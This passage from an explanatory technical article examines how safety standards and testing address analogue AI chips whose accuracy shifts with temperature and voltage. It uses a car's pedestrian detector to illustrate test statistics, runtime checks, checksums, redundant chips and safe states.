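| Conditions lie within those tested | More heat or cold, a lower voltage, older weights, or an untested combination | −15 °C with a weak battery |
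| The device detects a departure | A misplaced sensor, infrequent checks, or a check with the same fault as the chip | The sensor reads 60 °C when the chip is at 70 °C |
| The device reaches a safe state | No backup, or too little time | The driver relies on the detector and gets no warning |

### Temperature grades

Chips for cars normally have to pass AEC-Q100, the automotive industry's set of stress tests. All About Circuits lists its four temperature grades, which all start at −40 °C and go up to 85 °C for grade 3, 105 °C for grade 2, 125 °C for grade 1 and 150 °C for grade 0.

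Even grade 3 appears to cover both the January morning and the July afternoon. But a grade applies only to the chip as an electronic part, not to the network running on it. Texas Instruments' *Qualification summary FAQs* describes electrical tests at room temperature and at the hot end of the grade, before and after the stress. A chip passes if it still meets its specification, but the buyer has to find out how many of the network's answers change even when the chip's error stays within the permitted limit.

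Monolithic Power Systems' *Automotive Electronics Reliability Testing Starts and Ends with the Mission Profile* describes a life test in which 231 units run for 1,000 hours at 125 °C. With an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, the test ages them about as much as 8,600 hours at 87 °C. The guide's example car part runs for 12,000 hours over 15 years at that average temperature, so it needs a longer test. Even if all 231 units pass, we can be only 95% confident that no more than 1.3% of the chips from that factory would fail the same test.

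Car makers want failure levels in the single-digit parts per million. Showing a level of 5 per million with the older "test-to-pass" approach would require testing 600,000 units without a failure. SAE International calls extending the approach that far unfeasible in cost and time, and adds that it produces very little knowledge about how parts fail at the limits of their specification.

### Safety rules for parts that work or fail

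The main general standard for electronic safety systems is IEC 61508, and ISO 26262 adapts it for road vehicles. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety for Integrated Circuits* (2018) explains how engineers apply the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 to chips. It separates random hardware failures from systematic ones. A random hardware failure happens when a part breaks at an unpredictable time, so engineers estimate its rate. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the design or development, and only a design change can remove it.

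At safety integrity level 3, normally the highest for factory machinery, a safety function may have at most one dangerous failure per 10 million hours, or about one every 1,000 years. At least 99% of its failures must also be either harmless or detected.

The overheated detector does not fit these rules well. Every chip of that design would make the same error whenever the correction falls 10 °C short, so the error is not random. A draft of the next edition, CENELEC's *prEN IEC 61508-2:2025* (2025), classes failures from environmental stress as systematic. Engineers control systematic failures through design measures and do not estimate a rate for them. The detector could therefore meet its numerical limit for random failures even though that limit excludes errors caused by heat, its most likely source of wrong answers.

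The 2010 edition also recommends that factory tests for digital chips find 99% of stuck-at faults, in which a point in the circuit stays permanently at 0 or 1. A chip with a gain of 1.3 has no stuck points, so it would pass even a perfect test of this kind.

Engineers then sort failures into safe and dangerous ones. A broken brake switch is easy to classify, but a gain of 1.3 fits neither group because it is harmless for most images and dangerous for those the network classifies by a narrow margin.

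The limits are also per hour, while tests of a network count errors per image. A detector that processes 20 images a second handles 72,000 an hour. If one answer in 100,000 is wrong, it gives 0.72 wrong answers an hour, about seven million times the level 3 limit. Most single wrong answers do no harm, because designers can make the car act on several images together. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one image out of 100, and the misses are independent, it misses the same person in five images in a row only once in 10 billion times. But a shifted gain lasts much longer than five images, so it can make the detector miss the same pedestrian in all of them.

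The next edition of IEC 61508 may soon narrow some of these gaps. It will include a separate part for semiconductors, which will add guidance for analogue and mixed-signal chips, according to DIN's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems Part 2-1*. Exida, a certification company, says this part has over 100 pages, up from about 27 pages on semiconductors in the 2010 edition, and introduces a new way to analyse duplicate circuits on one chip.

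Another limit of ISO 26262 is that, according to ISO, its part on safety analysis does not cover the nominal performance of electronic systems, meaning how well they work when nothing is broken. An analogue chip that has no fault but becomes less accurate in the heat could fall under that exclusion.

### Documents on AI

Since 2024, standards bodies have tried to cover what the older rules leave out. ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, applies to unsafe behaviour caused by output insufficiencies, systematic errors or random hardware errors (ISO, 2024). A network that is not good enough at its task has an output insufficiency. This scope is wide enough to include an undamaged chip that gives wrong answers when hot, whichever of the three categories engineers put it in. The contents of the final draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), include fault models,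 assurance arguments and the choice between virtual and physical testing.

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in safety systems across all industries. The Bureau of Indian Standards reprinted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Its short clause on hardware says that AI chips can have random failures like any other chips, and refers readers to IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 for the types of fault. The report uses "drift" to mean changes in the input data or the task. One example is a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage. This is close to a change of operating point, but it happens in the sensor, not in the chip that runs the network.

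TR 5469 also describes deep networks as having low vulnerability to soft errors, such as bits flipped by radiation. This is reasonable for rare, scattered flips, but not for the clustered faults that Tung and colleagues simulated or for a shift in every cell of an analogue array.

Other parts of the document are more useful for analogue chips. It recommends training with simulated errors when hardware disturbances are predictable, and it includes environmental limits among the conditions that tests should cover. An engineer could use these passages to justify testing a network at several temperatures, although the document does not specify any.

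The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates the trained network from the version that runs on the aircraft. In the development process that EASA and the company Daedalean examined in a 2021 report, engineers first verify the trained model, then implement it on its target hardware and verify it again. The second verification should reveal a hardware shift if engineers run it at realistic temperatures and voltages. EASA's later *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (Level 2). EASA's first formal proposal for rules covers the same two levels, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

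Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is law, but it is much more general. It requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate and robust enough for their purpose, to perform consistently throughout their life, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults inside the system and in its surroundings. The maker must state the system's accuracy in the instructions. A chip that loses 12 points of accuracy at 60 °C hardly performs consistently, but the article sets no temperatures, voltages or error limits. It also applies to cars and aircraft only indirectly, through the separate rules for those industries. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* cites the section of the Act that contains Article 15 as a reason for the agency's rulemaking.

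| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Coverage of hardware conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AEC-Q100 | In use | Four temperature grades for the part, none for the network |
| IEC 61508 | 2010 edition in force; final vote on the new Part 2 closed on 13 November | Random failures by rate, environmental stress by design measures |
| ISO 26262 | 2018 edition in force; third edition in draft | Chip faults and faults with a shared cause |
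| ISO/PAS 8800 | First edition, December 2024 | Hardware errors and insufficient performance of AI |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in 2024; successor, TS 22440, in draft | Chip faults as random failures |
| EASA guidance | First proposal in November 2025; second planned for 2026 | Separate verification of the network after implementation |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Adopted in 2024 | Consistent performance and resilience to faults |

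UL Solutions did not expect the new version of ISO 26262 before 2027 (*What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262*, 2024). The successor to TR 5469 will contain requirements as well as advice, but BSI, the British standards body, reports no change in scope.

### How many trials a safety claim needs

If a chip gives a wrong answer with probability p in each trial, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). That chance falls to 5% when np is 3.0. After n trials without an error, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3/n.

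A tester needs 300,000 trials without an error to show that the error rate is below 1 in 100,000. That result covers one chip at one operating point. Five temperatures and three voltages make 15 operating points, so testing 20 chips at all of them takes 20 × 15 × 300,000 = 90 million trials.

The computing time is manageable. At 20 images a second, 300,000 images take just over four hours, so 20 chips working in parallel would finish all 300 combinations of chip and condition in under three days. Finding the images is harder because the trials must be independent. Four hours of continuous video contains about 300,000 images, but it may show the same few hundred pedestrians repeatedly. The tester can use one good set of images for every combination, but if that set contains no wheelchair users, for example, none of the 90 million trials will include one.

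The calculation also assumes that no errors occur. A single error raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need roughly 474,000 trials per combination instead of 300,000. Every pedestrian detector misses some people even with exact arithmetic, so it could not meet this target.

A more practical test compares the chip's answers with those of an exact digital copy of the network and counts the differences, which gives the flip rate. The images don't need labels, so the tester can use recordings of ordinary journeys. The flip rate puts an upper limit only on the errors that the hardware adds, so the tester has to establish the network's own accuracy separately.

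Even 90 million trials on 20 chips provide little evidence about untested chips. If all 20 pass, up to 14% of chips from the same factory could still fail. The maker would need to test 3,000 chips, with no failures, to bring that upper limit below 1 in 1,000.

TR 5469 likewise bases the size of a test on the target failure rate and the required confidence. It adds that the statistics hold only if the test data are similar enough to the data in use. For an analogue chip, the temperature, the voltage and the age of the weights must be similar too. Testing at four ages would raise the number of trials to 360 million.

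### Between the tested conditions

A maker that tests a chip at 0, 30 and 60 °C assumes that it also works at 45 °C. This interpolation is justified only if errors change smoothly with temperature and are no worse between two tested temperatures than at those temperatures.

It is reasonable to assume that the gain of an analogue array changes smoothly, because this follows from the device physics and agrees with the gradual shifts on the heated BrainScaleS-2 chip. But errors can be largest in the middle of the range, as Lombardo and colleagues found for phase-change memory at very low temperatures. A correction circuit can also introduce sudden changes. Singh and colleagues' chip, for example, recalibrates only after the temperature has moved by a set amount, so its error can build up and then drop.

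Extending a trend beyond the tested range is much riskier on an undervolted digital chip. A maker who tested Salami and colleagues' FPGA boards at 0.85 and 0.57 volts could trust them at voltages in between, but the boards fail only 30 millivolts below that range.

Testing temperature and voltage separately can miss failures caused by their combined effects. In the pedestrian detector, cold raises the read voltage that the chip needs and lowers the voltage that the battery can supply. The detector could therefore pass at −15 °C on a laboratory power supply and at 30 °C with a weak battery, but fail at −15 °C with a weak battery.

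The maker can run fewer full tests by first measuring the gain and error of each column. This takes only a few hundred multiplications with known results, so the maker can repeat it every 2 or 3 °C at several voltages, then run the full image set only where the errors are largest. This works if the measured errors are the ones that change the network's answers. To check that, the maker can simulate the network with those errors and compare the predicted flip rate with the real one.

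### Checks while the chip is running

A device can use a sensor to detect when it has left its tested range. Infineon's *Die temperature sensor (DTS)* describes an automotive chip with several temperature sensors near its hot spots, alarms at upper and lower limits, and spare sensors with a different power supply.

If the pedestrian detector had alarms at 0 and 60 °C, its sensor would catch the January failure immediately. It would miss the July one, because it reads 60 °C when the chip is at 70 °C. The maker could move the sensor next to the array, or lower the upper alarm to 50 °C to allow for the sensor's 10 °C error. Lowering the alarm would make the detector unavailable more often in summer.

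Similarly, a voltage sensor that takes a reading every millisecond can miss a dip that lasts a microsecond, which may be long enough to spoil a calculation. Sensors also cannot detect drifted weights or a damaged cell, because these can cause wrong answers at a normal temperature and voltage.

A device can test its whole calculation by occasionally running a few stored images and comparing the results with those recorded at the factory. If a change in conditions flips 1% of all answers, the chance that 20 ordinary images include a flipped answer is only 18%. The chance rises to 99% if the maker chooses images whose top two scores are close, and 20% of those flip. Comparing raw scores works better than comparing answers, because a gain of 1.3 makes the scores visibly too large even when the answer stays the same. The maker should include images from every class, because heat and cold can affect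 different classes.

A checksum tests the real calculation as it happens. TR 5469 lists this approach, called algorithm-based fault tolerance, as a form of redundancy. The designer adds a column to the weight matrix, and each entry in that column is the sum of the other weights in its row. The output of the extra column should then equal the sum of the other outputs.

The earlier neuron, with inputs 2, 1 and 3 and weights 10, 20 and 5, gives 55. A second neuron with the same inputs and weights 4, 1 and 2 gives 15. The checksum column has weights 14, 21 and 7, so it gives 28 + 21 + 21 = 70, which equals 55 + 15. If a late carry turns the 55 into 39, the outputs add up to 54 instead of 70, and the chip detects the error.

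If the checksum column is in the same analogue array, however, it cannot detect a change of gain. When heat raises every current by 10%, the outputs become 60.5 and 16.5, which add up to 77. The checksum also rises from 70 to 77, so the two still match. The chip has to calculate the checksum in digital logic at a safe voltage, where it stays at 70. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this adds 1,000 multiplications to the layer's one million.

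Even a digital checksum can miss errors on an analogue chip. If each of 1,000 outputs has independent noise of 1 step, their sum has noise of about 32 steps, which can hide an error of 20 steps in one output. If positive and negative outputs nearly cancel, a 30% change in gain also hardly alters the sum. Checking many different inputs makes it unlikely that the outputs cancel every time.

### Two identical chips on one hot board

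Another option is to run the network on two chips and compare their answers. If each chip makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 images and the errors are independent, both make one on the same image once in a million images.

Two duplicate chips may not fail independently. Analog Devices lists a shared power supply, a shared clock and temperature among the causes that can affect both circuits alike, so that a comparator detects no difference. Engineers describe this with a factor β, the share of failures that have a common cause. If each chip fails on one image in 1,000 and β is 10%, both fail together about once in 10,000 images, a hundred times as often as independent chips would. Analog Devices explains in an article on the failure-rate formula that a duplicated system's failure rate cannot fall below β times the rate of undetected dangerous failures in one channel.

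The tables in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 give values of 1%, 5% or 10% for β, and its rules for duplicate digital circuits on one chip require a value below 25%. These values suit parts that usually fail independently. When heat shifts the gain of two identical analogue chips, they share nearly all of the error, so β is close to 100% and the second chip adds almost no protection.

In July, the detector's two chips might have gains of 1.30 and 1.32. The comparator tolerates that difference, so it raises no alarm when both chips report a pedestrian on an empty street. In January, both chips miss a real pedestrian because they share a weak battery. The second chip helps mainly with faults that affect only one chip, such as a damaged cell.

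The two channels therefore need to differ in how they respond to heat and voltage. TR 5469 lists different hardware, different sensors and different training data among the ways to make duplicates diverse. The detector could run the same network on a digital chip at full voltage, with its own power supply. That chip would keep a gain of 1 in the heat, so its answers would differ from the analogue chip's, but it would repeat any mistake the network makes in exact arithmetic. If the digital chip uses ten times as much energy per image as the analogue one, checking every image would cancel the energy saving from analogue computing, while checking one image in 50 would add 20% to the analogue chip's energy use.

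The same principle applies to the sensors. Texas Instruments (2024) recommends checking one supply with two different types of voltage monitor, so that a single weakness is less likely to disable both. According to Analog Devices, some independent assessors also insist that the power monitor be on a separate chip from the circuit it protects.

### Reaching a safe state

Many machines have an obvious safe state, such as a motor that stops when a guard door opens. But switching off a pedestrian detector protects nobody unless the driver or another system takes over.

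How long a fault can go undetected depends on how often the checks run. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 830 metres in a minute, so if the detector runs its stored images once a minute, it can give wrong answers for that whole distance before a check reveals the fault. Running five stored images every five seconds shortens the distance to about 70 metres and uses 5% of the detector's capacity. That is still too far to protect a pedestrian 30 metres away, which would require a check that covers every image, such as the digital checksum.

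On the January morning, the temperature sensor detects the cold before the car moves, so there is time for a simple response. The detector can warn the driver that it is not working and heat itself back to its tested range, although the heater drains an already weak battery. A driverless car would have to wait or use another sensor that works in the cold.

An alarm also has a drawback when it works correctly. If a detector switches itself off on every frosty morning, it gives no wrong answers then, but pedestrians lose its protection when the roads are icy and the mornings dark. The maker can avoid this only by extending the tested range to −15 °C with a weak battery, or by fitting a power supply that keeps the chip within the range already tested.
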